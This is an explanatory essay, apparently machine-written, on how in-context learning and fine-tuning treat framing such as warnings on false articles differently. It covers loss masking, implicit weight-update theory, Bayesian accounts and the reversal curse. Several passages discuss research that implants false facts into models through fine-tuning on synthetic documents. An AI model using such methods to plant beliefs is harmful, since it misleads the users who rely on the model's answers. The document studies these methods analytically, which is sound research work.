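# Why in-context learning and gradient training treat the same framing differently

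## How a model learns from a prompt and from a weight update

Text can change a language model's answers in two ways. The first is in-context learning, in which a user puts the text in the prompt, the input from which the model computes its answer. The effect lasts as long as the text stays there. The second is gradient training, in which a developer trains the model on the text. This changes the numbers inside the model, so it can affect any later answer, including answers to people who have never seen the text. The gradient is the calculation that sets the size and direction of each change.

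Text in a prompt or in training data often comes with framing that indicates how to interpret it, such as a byline, a note that the story is a hoax, or a request to play along. Developers rely on this framing when they handle false or harmful material, so it matters to AI safety whether a warning that works in a prompt also works in training data.

### Next-token prediction and the gradient step

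*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's simplified example with a four-word vocabulary, the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Models can answer questions this way because answers tend to follow questions in their training text.

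The model computes the probability of the next token, $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, from its context and its weights. The context, $x_{<t}$, is the string of tokens before position $t$. The weights, $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers in the model's network (Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them). In-context learning changes $x_{<t}$ and leaves $\theta$ alone, while gradient training changes $\theta$.

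Training needs a score for how badly the model predicted a text. The usual one, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text above continues with "all", the loss at that position is 0.82 (in natural logarithms); if it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. Averaged over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

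At every position, the training program gives the model the true preceding tokens, regardless of what the model would have produced. This is called teacher forcing. The prediction for the tenth word of an article therefore depends on the article's first nine words and on any text that comes before the article.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. One gradient step moves all the weights the other way:

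$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes as the size of a step in the direction of steepest descent.

At each position, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the true next token is "that", which has a probability of 0.08. The gradient pushes the score of "that" up with a strength of 0.92 (one minus its probability) and pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to that token's probability, so "all" is pushed down the most. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the loss contains no explicit penalty for the wrong tokens. Their probabilities fall because the total has to stay at one.

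The loss at a token depends only on the probability the model assigns to that token, so a true sentence and a false one produce the same loss if the model assigns their tokens the same probabilities. The training program carries the correction back through the layers and adjusts weights that the model also uses to predict every other text. A training step on one article can therefore change the model's answer to a question that never mentions the article.

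### Fine-tuning, adapters and masks

Developers first run this procedure on up to tens of trillions of tokens of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the gradient training of the pretrained model on a smaller dataset, often with the same loss. Jurafsky and Martin note that the term covers updating all the weights, some of them, or only the weights of extra circuitry added for the purpose.

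Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. Developers can instead train added weights, usually in a small adapter, and the most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the network computes with $W + BA$. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 67 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 adjusts about 262,000. The developer can detach the adapter after training, but it takes part in every prediction while it is attached, so it counts as a weight update.

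A developer can also choose which tokens count towards the loss. In *loss masking* each token's term gets a factor $m_t$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) follows the standard practice for training chat assistants, which multiplies the loss by one on the assistant's words and by zero on the user's. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model should learn to write responses and doesn't need to predict questions. However, *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) includes the instruction in the loss as well as the response, and Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) study factors between zero and one in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*.

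Masking a token only removes the pressure to predict it. The token stays in the context and still influences the prediction of everything after it. So if a developer masks a warning at the top of an article, the model still learns the article's words *given the warning*. If the developer leaves the warning unmasked, the model also learns to produce warnings.

### In-context learning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the term "in-context learning" widely known with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Their model, GPT-3, could perform a task given an instruction, a few worked examples, or both, without any gradient updates. They typically gave it 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in its context of 2,048 tokens. They left open whether such a model learns something new from the examples or recognises a task from pretraining.

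*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context learning broadly, counting any sequence in which earlier context substantially improves the prediction of what comes later. This covers instructions, explanations and role prompts, such as a line announcing that a masterful French translator is about to translate a phrase. It also covers a warning on an article, which a definition built around worked examples would miss. The warning helps prediction because people write different things after a text marked as false than after the same text unmarked. In this broad sense, in-context learning is any change in a model's answers that text in its prompt causes while the weights stay fixed. Only the context and the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes to make a prediction) change, and a fresh prompt starts without those activations.

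### Three kinds of frame

A frame consists of words that tell a reader how to take a text. Take the false sentence "Bakers bake cakes at 450 °F." (The usual figure is 350 °F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use this error as one of the false facts that they try to implant in models.) Here it is with each kind of frame:

- **Source:** "From the handbook of the national bakers' guild: bakers bake cakes at 450 °F."
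- **Hedge or warning:** "The following claim is false: bakers bake cakes at 450 °F."
- **Instruction:** "Answer as if this were true: bakers bake cakes at 450 °F."

With a source frame, the reader has to judge how far to believe the sentence from what they know about the guild. A warning is directly about whether the sentence is true, and so is a hedge ("some bakers suspect that..."), though more weakly. The instruction is about how to act, so someone can follow it perfectly while remaining sure that cakes bake at 350 °F.

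Real frames are often mixtures. In one training set-up, Slocum and colleagues combine a warning with an instruction by stating that a set of facts is false and then adding "you must pretend as if these facts are true".

Pretraining already uses source frames to improve efficiency. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" above each document and masks it from the loss. It drops the line for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without one. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) attaches a longer label giving content type, language, domain and source. It counts the label in the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens and masks it after that.

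A label's position also affects the two routes differently. *Beyond URLs* (2025) compares labels placed before a document, which are masked from the training loss, with labels placed after it, which the model learns to predict. A left-to-right model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so during training, a warning at the bottom of an article can't affect how it predicts the article's text. The most the model can learn from the warning is that articles like this one end in warnings. In a prompt, a warning at the bottom of an article still comes before the answer, so the model can use it.

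### One false article, two routes

Suppose a news article begins with the line "This article is false" and reports that professional bakers have moved to 450 °F. A researcher wants to know what the model will then give as the right temperature for a cake.

Suppose the researcher puts the warning, the article and the question into a prompt. The model computes

$$p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{warning}, \text{article}, \text{question})$$

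and the warning is among the tokens behind every word of the answer. Nothing guarantees a good answer. But the model has what it needs to reply that the article is marked as false and the usual temperature is 350 °F. Its weights have not moved, and the next conversation starts as if the article did not exist.

Now suppose the researcher trains on the same page. This time there is no question and no answer. The training program goes through the article token by token and at some point reaches "450". Say the model gives that token a probability of 0.05, given the warning and the sentence so far. The loss there is about 3.0, and the gradient step makes "450" more probable. After many such steps the probability might stand at 0.9 and the loss at about 0.1. The warning was in the context throughout, and it did nothing to reverse the push, since "450" really is the next word of the article, false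 or not. Then the researcher opens an empty prompt and asks about cakes. The model computes

$$p_{\theta'}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

with new weights, no article and no warning. At no point did training measure this quantity.

A model with a low training loss on the article may give 450 °F only beneath such a warning, or it may give it to anyone who asks. The loss can be low in both cases, so a researcher has to question the trained model to find out which it does. Slocum and colleagues did this after training models on false documents with warnings, to test whether their method of implanting facts would still work on future models that recognise such documents as false. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. A model with the article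 in its prompt can read the warning as it answers, but a fine-tuned model can use the warning only if it remembers it together with the article.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

The cake example changed both whether the model learned from a prompt or a weight update and whether the warning was present at test time. If the prompted model answers 350 °F and the trained model answers 450 °F, either change could explain the difference. Separating their effects requires testing other combinations of the two.

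| Arrangement | Weights | Text before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with warning | original | warning, article, question |
| Prompt without warning | original | article, question |
| Trained with warning, plain test | trained on warning and article | question |
| Trained with warning, warned test | trained on warning and article | warning, question |
| Trained without warning, plain test | trained on article alone | question |

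A study should compare the warning's effect in a prompt with its effect in training. The effect in a prompt is the difference in answers between the two prompted arrangements, one with the warning and one without. The effect in training is the difference in answers between models trained with and without the warning, when both get the plain question. Testing the trained model with the warning back in the prompt shows whether its answer depends on the warning being there.

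*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) formally defines the two routes but leaves this choice out. In one route, a frozen model has the data in its context. In the other, a model has the data in its weights and gets the query with an empty context. This is reasonable for plain data, but with framed data the empty context also removes the frame, and a study should say so.

The amount of text is harder to equalise. Slocum and colleagues compare the best of 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) with fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. That suits their aim of finding the method that implants a fact most deeply, but it does not isolate the effect of the route. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by placing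 the whole training set in the prompt, though it cuts the largest datasets to an eighth of their size because very long contexts caused interference. Ghosh and colleagues give both routes the same strings, with 50 passes for fine-tuning and between 1 and 16 repetitions in the prompt, and then compare each route at its best setting. They attribute the mixed results of earlier comparisons partly to unequal treatment, such as fine-tuning for a single pass. There is no natural way to convert copies in a prompt into gradient steps, and comparing one of each is not obviously fair, but a study can report the number of copies it used and, better, vary that number.

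A comparison of articles with and without a warning also has to apply the same mask to both, since otherwise the mask could explain any difference. *MathShikkha* (2026) does this when it compares two styles of training answer for mathematics problems.

Comparing the two routes also requires a common measure of learning. Ghosh and colleagues argue against comparing raw loss across the routes, because the prompt and the weights both differ. They instead check whether a model gives correct strings a higher probability than near-miss incorrect ones. Chlon and Huang do compare losses, but they measure how far each falls below the loss of the untouched model with an empty context. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1/16 to 1/2, for example, the loss falls by three bits. Their analysis shows that this measure can mislead, because a context that carries no information about the query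 can still reduce the loss by correcting the model's general expectations, such as those about the format of an answer. For the cake article, the simplest safeguard is to ask each model the same question and check whether "450" or "350" gets the higher probability, which is close to the test that Ghosh and colleagues propose. The two answers have the same form, so a prompt that teaches only the form should favour neither.

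## A transformer that solves linear regression from its prompt

A theory from 2022 proposes that in-context learning works much like gradient training, even though only gradient training changes the model's weights. According to the theory, when a model answers a prompt containing worked examples, its activations go through the arithmetic of gradient descent (one gradient step after another) on those examples. If this were true of language models in general, one might expect a warning to have the same effect in a prompt as in training data. But the proofs concern a much smaller case, in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, fits a line to a few points.

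### One attention layer and one gradient step

Linear regression means finding the weight $w$ for which $wx$ best predicts a label $y$. The prompt holds labelled pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ and then a test input $x_*$ without a label. To solve this by gradient descent, start from $w = 0$ and use the squared loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

The gradient is $\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$, which at $w = 0$ comes to $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives

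$$w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = w_1 x_* = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_*)$$

A transformer uses attention to move information between positions in its input. At each position, the layer multiplies the activations by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it compares that position's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every available position, then sums the values $v_i$, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Ordinary attention first passes the match scores through a softmax. Linear attention, a simplification common in theoretical work, skips the softmax, so the layer adds $\sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\,v_i$.

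We can choose the matrices so that the key is $x_i$, the query is $x_*$, the value is $y_i$, and a final matrix multiplies the result by $\eta$. The layer's output is then $\eta \sum_i (x_* x_i)\,y_i$, which is the prediction after one gradient step. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same derivation for vector inputs, with the loss averaged over the examples.

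Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.1 and a test input of 3. By gradient descent:

$$w_1 = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1.0, \qquad \hat{y} = 1.0 \times 3 = 3.0$$

By attention:

$$\hat{y} = 0.1 \times \big[(3 \times 1) \times 2 + (3 \times 2) \times 4\big] = 0.1 \times (6 + 24) = 3.0$$

The answers agree, though the attention layer's own matrices are the same afterwards as before. (3.0 is also a poor answer. The pairs lie on the line $y = 2x$, so the best answer is 6, and one step gets halfway there. A second step would bring the weight to 1.5 and a third to 1.75. A transformer needs more layers to take more steps.)

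Johannes von Oswald and colleagues devised this construction. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, write out its matrices for a nonzero starting weight $W_0$, where the value at each position is the prediction error $W_0 x_i - y_i$ instead of the label. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved a related result for a fuller transformer, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. Their version handles one example at a time. It copies $x_i$ next to $y_i$, computes $w x_i$, subtracts the label, multiplies the error by $x_i$, adjusts $w$, and carries the new $w$ to the test input. The number of layers this takes does not grow with the size of the input.

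### What trained regression models compute

Suitable weights can exist without training finding them. For a single layer of linear attention, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that any weights that minimise the training loss on its linear regression prompts carry out one step of gradient descent, with some positive learning rate.

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of various depths on regression prompts of 40 pairs and compared their predictions with those of textbook algorithms. A one-layer model came closest to a single gradient step, though even that match was poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda w^2$ for large weights. Models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, the exact best fit. For the two pairs above, least squares gives 6, and ridge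 regression gives $30/(5 + \lambda)$.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to recover intermediate quantities from a 16-layer model's activations. The probes could recover the sum $\sum_i x_i y_i$ from around layer 7 and the fitted weights from around layer 12, the order in which someone would compute them by hand. A probe can recover a quantity that the model never uses, so this is only suggestive evidence that the model builds a small regression model inside its activations.

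Researchers disagree about whether this process is gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that deeper transformers implement a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope and so needs fewer steps. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs weights that approximately reproduce two gradient steps, but finds that training mainly produces the closed-form solution, the formula that gives the best fit directly. In a comment on the Alignment Forum page *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, Von Oswald agreed that his group had explained the inner workings only of transformers made purely of attention layers, and only on the simple problems they studied.

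*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) later studied a setup closer to real models in some respects. It replaced regression with classification and trained with cross-entropy loss, as language models do, though the prompts were still lists of labelled points. The paper shows that one layer of softmax attention can carry out a variant of gradient descent in which examples near the test input count for more and the step shrinks when there are many of them. The trained one-layer models behaved much like this.

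### An instruction among the pairs

Suppose the prompt also contains the sentence "these labels have the wrong sign". A reader who follows this sentence changes the labels to −2 and −4, takes the same gradient step, gets a weight of −1.0 and answers −3.0. The gradient step on the original labels still gives 3.0, as does the attention layer built to imitate it, and no positive learning rate would make that answer negative.

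The construction cannot represent the framing sentence, because every token is a pair of numbers and the loss depends only on those pairs. The theorems therefore do not cover framing.

A transformer could follow the instruction with some extra operations. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a single layer can copy numbers from an earlier position to a later one, or multiply numbers held at the same position. So if the instruction put a −1 into the activations, one layer could copy it to each pair and another could multiply the labels by it. The attention sum would then be −3.0. If the instruction came after the pairs, a left-to-right model could no longer change them, but it could multiply the finished sum by −1 and get the same answer. Neither operation is a gradient step on the pairs. The model would also have to learn what the instruction means, which it couldn't do from training only on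 bare pairs.

To answer −3.0, a model must use one part of its prompt to decide what to do with another part. Gradient descent on the labels contains no such operation, so the regression theory does not answer the question of frames. Fine-tuning a language model on a page with this sentence and these pairs still makes the written labels, 2 and 4, more probable.

### Context as a rank-one weight change

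A more general result appeared in 2025. It covers ordinary softmax attention and any prompt, including one with instructions in it, and the weights need no special values. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying that output by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query on its own, and let $\Delta a$ be what the context adds to it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked for a change $M$ to the weights that would let the network do without the context. It has to satisfy

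$$(W + M)\,a = W(a + \Delta a), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad M a = W \Delta a$$

Many matrices do. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$M = \frac{(W \Delta a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $M$ by $a$ confirms this, because $a^\top a$ equals $\lVert a \rVert^2$ and cancels the denominator, leaving $W \Delta a$. Since $M$ is a column times a row, it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. It is an implicit weight update because the model never computes $M$ and its weights don't change, but its output is the same as if the context were removed and $M$ were added to the weights.

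Here is a small case:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the context, the network gets $W(a + \Delta a) = (4, 4)$. Without it, the original weights give $Wa = (2, 3)$ and the change adds $Ma = (2, 1)$, which again makes (4, 4).

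The same $M$ does not work for a different query whose attention output without the context is $(2, -1)$. Multiplying that vector by $M$ gives zero, so the layer's output is the same as it would be without the context. If the context again adds $(1, 0)$ to the attention output, this query needs a different matrix, with rows $(0.8, -0.4)$ and $(0.4, -0.2)$. The implicit weight update therefore has to be recomputed for each query, and for each new token in a generated answer, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every query.

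Dherin and colleagues tried to bridge this difference by fitting one fixed change to as many as 100 sample queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs for new queries approached those of the model with the full context as the number of samples grew. This is encouraging for prompt compression, but a page of instructions might not compress as well as a regression prompt, where the same simple rule applies to every query.

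The implicit weight update is also not a training gradient. Dherin and colleagues show that, as the context grows one token at a time, the successive updates have the form of gradient steps, but they point out that this is a matter of algebra. In any sequence of changes $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, each change is a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss $-\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)/h$. That loss is constructed from a known $G_i$, whereas in training the loss comes first and the gradient follows from it. The implicit update and the training gradient coincide in special cases, such as linear attention with weights like those in the regression construction. Dherin and colleagues also fine-tuned a regression model on the same examples they had put in its context, and found that the fine-tuning and implicit weight changes pointed in similar directions.

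The implicit update and a gradient step can have opposite effects for a framed text. If the false cake article and its warning are both in the prompt, $\Delta a$ includes the effect of both. If the model answers 350 °F, the implicit updates across all its layers also yield 350 °F, because they reproduce whatever the model does with that prompt. A gradient step on the article raises the probability of "450". Context therefore acts like a change of weights, but we can't infer from this what training on that context would do.

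The original version of the result had some technical limits. According to Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, it covered only the last token and the first transformer block (an attention layer with its feed-forward network), and it did not quite match the wiring of standard models. Their generalisation, from December 2025, covers any token in any block and includes layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in nearly all transformers. If $f$ is the complete input to the feed-forward network without the context and $g_i$ is its input at position $i$ with the context, the change is

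$$M_i = \frac{W(g_i - f)\,f^\top}{\lVert f \rVert^2}$$

Standard blocks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add it to the output. Some of the context's effect therefore bypasses $W$, and a change to the network's final bias (a vector added at the end) makes up for this. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the formula for one step of generation on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Dherin and colleagues, whose later version also covers stacked blocks, found agreement to about one part in a million in a ten-layer model. Because the identity is exact, such tests mainly check for rounding errors and provide little evidence about how a language model comes to use a warning.

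### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The main rival account starts from pretraining. Documents on the internet come in many kinds, and a model that predicts them well must work out from the opening lines what kind it is dealing with. On this view the examples in a prompt are evidence about the task at hand, and the model already learned the task itself during pretraining. Xie and colleagues put the idea forward in 2021 as implicit Bayesian inference. In the summary that Shen and colleagues give, the model maps the examples to a latent concept, an unstated task or topic that it picked up in pretraining. In symbols, with $c$ standing for the concept:

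$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

This formula can handle an instruction without any changes. Suppose there are only two concepts, "continue the pattern", which gives 6 for an input of 3, and "undo a sign error", which gives −6. Sign errors are rare, so let the prior probabilities be 0.99 for the first concept and 0.01 for the second. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit both concepts equally well. If the sentence "these labels have the wrong sign" is a thousand times more likely in a text about a sign error, the odds become 10 to 0.99 in favor of the second concept, and the model should answer −6 with a probability of about 0.91. Warnings and source lines are also evidence about what sort of text this is.

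That flexibility is a strength but also a reason for caution, because a suitable choice of concepts and priors can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. The formula also doesn't specify how a network would compute the sum.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Dherin and colleagues review work by Min and colleagues, who replaced the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones and saw no dramatic drop in performance. This suggests that the examples mostly served to identify a familiar task. Wei and colleagues later found that the result depends on model size, with larger models beginning to learn from switched labels.

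For linear regression the two accounts overlap. Suppose the true weight comes from a bell curve around zero with variance $\tau^2$, and each label carries random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best Bayesian estimate is then ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4):

$$\hat{w} = \frac{10}{5 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

If the noise variance is five times the prior variance, the weight is 1.0 and the answer for 3 is 3.0, the same as after one gradient step. With almost no noise, the answer approaches 6. So we can't tell from an answer of 3.0 alone which process produced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes gradient descent as an iterative approximation to this Bayesian answer. When Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise in their training prompts, the ridge penalty that best described a large model's predictions always matched the one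 given by the Bayesian formula. In this setting, Bayes' rule specifies the right answer and an optimization algorithm is one way to compute it, so the two explanations are compatible.

It is still unclear whether a model recognises a task or works out a new one, a question Brown and colleagues left open for GPT-3. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied it in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains in the set, the network stored each chain's probabilities in its weights and used the context to identify the right one, but it failed on sequences from new chains. With many chains, it found earlier occurrences of the current state in the context and predicted whatever had tended to follow, a method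 that also works on new chains. With an intermediate number, it first learned this general method, then gradually shifted to memorising the chains as training continued.

Gibson and colleagues traced these strategies to different circuits by replacing the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how far the prediction moved. Each strategy's predictions matched Bayesian ones, one starting from knowledge of the exact list of chains and the other from knowledge of only the general distribution the chains came from. At least in this toy setting, either answer to the question can be right, depending on how diverse the training data is.

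### Evidence from pretrained language models

Shen and colleagues object that the regression results show only that some set of weights makes a transformer simulate gradient descent on some task, not that ordinary pretraining leads to such weights. Von Oswald and Akyürek each trained their models only on regression prompts in the same format as the test, while language models train on natural text.

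The constructed weights also differ from those of trained models. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, von Oswald's construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and Shen and colleagues found nothing close to that. The factor $\eta/n$ is also a problem because it depends on the number of examples in the prompt, which can change while the weights stay fixed.

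Shen and colleagues' best-known argument is that in-context learning in real models depends on the order of the examples, while a gradient step on a whole batch does not. The gradient step adds up the examples' contributions, and the sum is the same in any order, just as 6 + 24 equals 24 + 6 in the worked example. They confirmed that order affects in-context learning by testing LLaMa-7B with ten orderings of eight news-classification examples, and concluded that the two procedures cannot be equivalent.

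Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that the discrepancy goes away if one applies the gradient steps one example at a time. Order can indeed matter then. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 2) and a learning rate of 0.1, taking (1, 2) first ends at a weight of 0.52, and taking (2, 2) first ends at 0.56. But Shen and colleagues also tested one-at-a-time training, along with a popular variant called Adam, and in-context learning was still considerably more sensitive to order. So the reply rescues the logical possibility of an equivalence without explaining the size of the effect. (The implicit weight update of Dherin and colleagues escapes this objection altogether, since it changes with the order whenever the model's output does.)

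Shen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning directly in LLaMa-7B. They put between one and eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on the same examples for 200 passes, and looked at the ten most probable next tokens. The prompted and fine-tuned models had fewer of these tokens in common than two prompted models given the same examples in different orders. The gap remained when they trained only one value matrix, chosen as a guess at where a hidden regression model might be. Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. The fine-tuned model classified 42% of news items correctly after training on eight examples and 69% after training on 512. Because 200 passes over eight examples is a very different procedure from one small training step, these results are stronger evidence against a general equivalence than against the regression theorems. Shen and colleagues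 call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

Dai and colleagues reported that in-context learning in GPT-style language models resembles fine-tuning, because both shift the outputs of the attention layers in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 1.3-billion-weight model and added a control, an untrained network with random weights that could not learn in context. The untrained network scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets. On the SST2 film reviews, for example, the similarity was 0.09 for the untrained network and 0.05 for the trained one, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets on a second measure, based on where attention goes. Still, a similarity that also appears in a network incapable of in-context learning is weak evidence about how in-context learning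 works.

Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural mismatch. In a prompted model, information flows upwards, so the context's effect on a layer depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the change to each layer depends on the gradient passed back from the layers above. When they altered fine-tuning so that each layer learned from its own provisional prediction, the average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, though both scores are low.

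Much of the dispute arises because "gradient descent" is used in two senses. In the regression work, the gradient is taken with respect to the weights of a tiny model such as $wx$, which exists only in the transformer's activations while it processes the prompt. Dai and colleagues instead make a claim about gradients with respect to the transformer's own weights. The evidence for the tiny model is good, at least in small transformers trained for the purpose. But fine-tuning on an article with a warning attached changes the transformer's own weights, and the case that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent is weakest for those weights.

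## Invented facts given in a prompt or by fine-tuning

The effect of a frame is easier to understand once we know how models learn a plain fact from a prompt and from fine-tuning. Researchers study this with invented facts, since any real fact may have appeared in the pretraining data. They put the facts in a prompt or fine-tune a model on them, then ask questions whose answers follow from the facts but don't appear in them word for word.

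### The reversal curse

If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a language model trained on the first sentence does not learn the second. They invented celebrities like Barrington and stated each fact in 30 different wordings. For 30 of the celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and asked about each celebrity in both directions. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these shares of correct answers:

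| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is partly an artefact of scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

A model could score zero and still have learned a weak link, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the dataset. Across four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, they found no significant difference in any run. A larger dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help. Neither did adding a third group of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, which might have taught the model that such facts can be reversed.

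Instructions showed the same pattern. Llama-1 models trained on sentences of the form "Answer this question with that answer" got over 80% of the questions right. When the sentences had the form "Answer with that when you see this question", the models got under 7% right, even though the training data also contained 1,000 solved examples.

The cause is visible in what the loss measures. Training on name-first sentences raises $p(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$, while the reversed question depends on $p(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

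$$p(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) = \frac{p(\text{description} \mid \text{name})\; p(\text{name})}{p(\text{description})}$$

Suppose there are a thousand equally likely names, and the description follows each with probability 0.001. Training then raises this probability to 0.9 for Barrington alone. On hearing the description, someone who reasoned consistently would now give Barrington a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.999), or about 0.47, up from 0.001. But a transformer predicts the description from the name and the name from the description separately, though it uses the same weights for both. Training on name-first sentences never scored its prediction of the name from the description, because the description had not yet appeared when the model had to predict the name. Berglund and colleagues call the gradient update "myopic" for this reason.

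Later work supports this explanation. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods in which the model fills in hidden words. These methods can produce correct reversals, but only if the model has to predict the entity at the start of the fact during training. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, partly overcame the curse by adding sentences that link a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This raised the share of correct reversals from almost zero to 50% in a model with a billion weights.

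The reversal curse mostly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues stated a fact in one order and asked for it in the other, nearly every size of GPT-3 scored 100%, and the smallest model scored lowest, at 96.67%. Attention can reach both the name and the description in the prompt, so the model can copy whichever one the question calls for. However, this test was easier than the one after fine-tuning, because the prompt held the one relevant fact and three worked examples of the task, while the training set held 90 facts.

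### The whole training set in the prompt

In a 2025 study, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made the comparison fairer by placing a whole training set in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and separately fine-tuning the same model on the same documents. On the reversed questions about fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model had near-zero accuracy and the prompted model had near-perfect accuracy. The fine-tuned model favored names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the question was. Because the prompt contained the whole training set, its advantage doesn't come from someone having picked out the relevant fact in advance.

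They then built datasets from nonsense words, which rule out help from pretraining more thoroughly. The simplest test is again a reversal, such as inferring from "trillips are taller than zax" that zax are shorter than trillips. Another uses syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third (if all zax are trillips and all trillips are momps, then all zax are momps). The largest dataset takes a real hierarchy of categories and properties, like dogs being mammals and mammals being warm-blooded, and replaces the words with nonsense.

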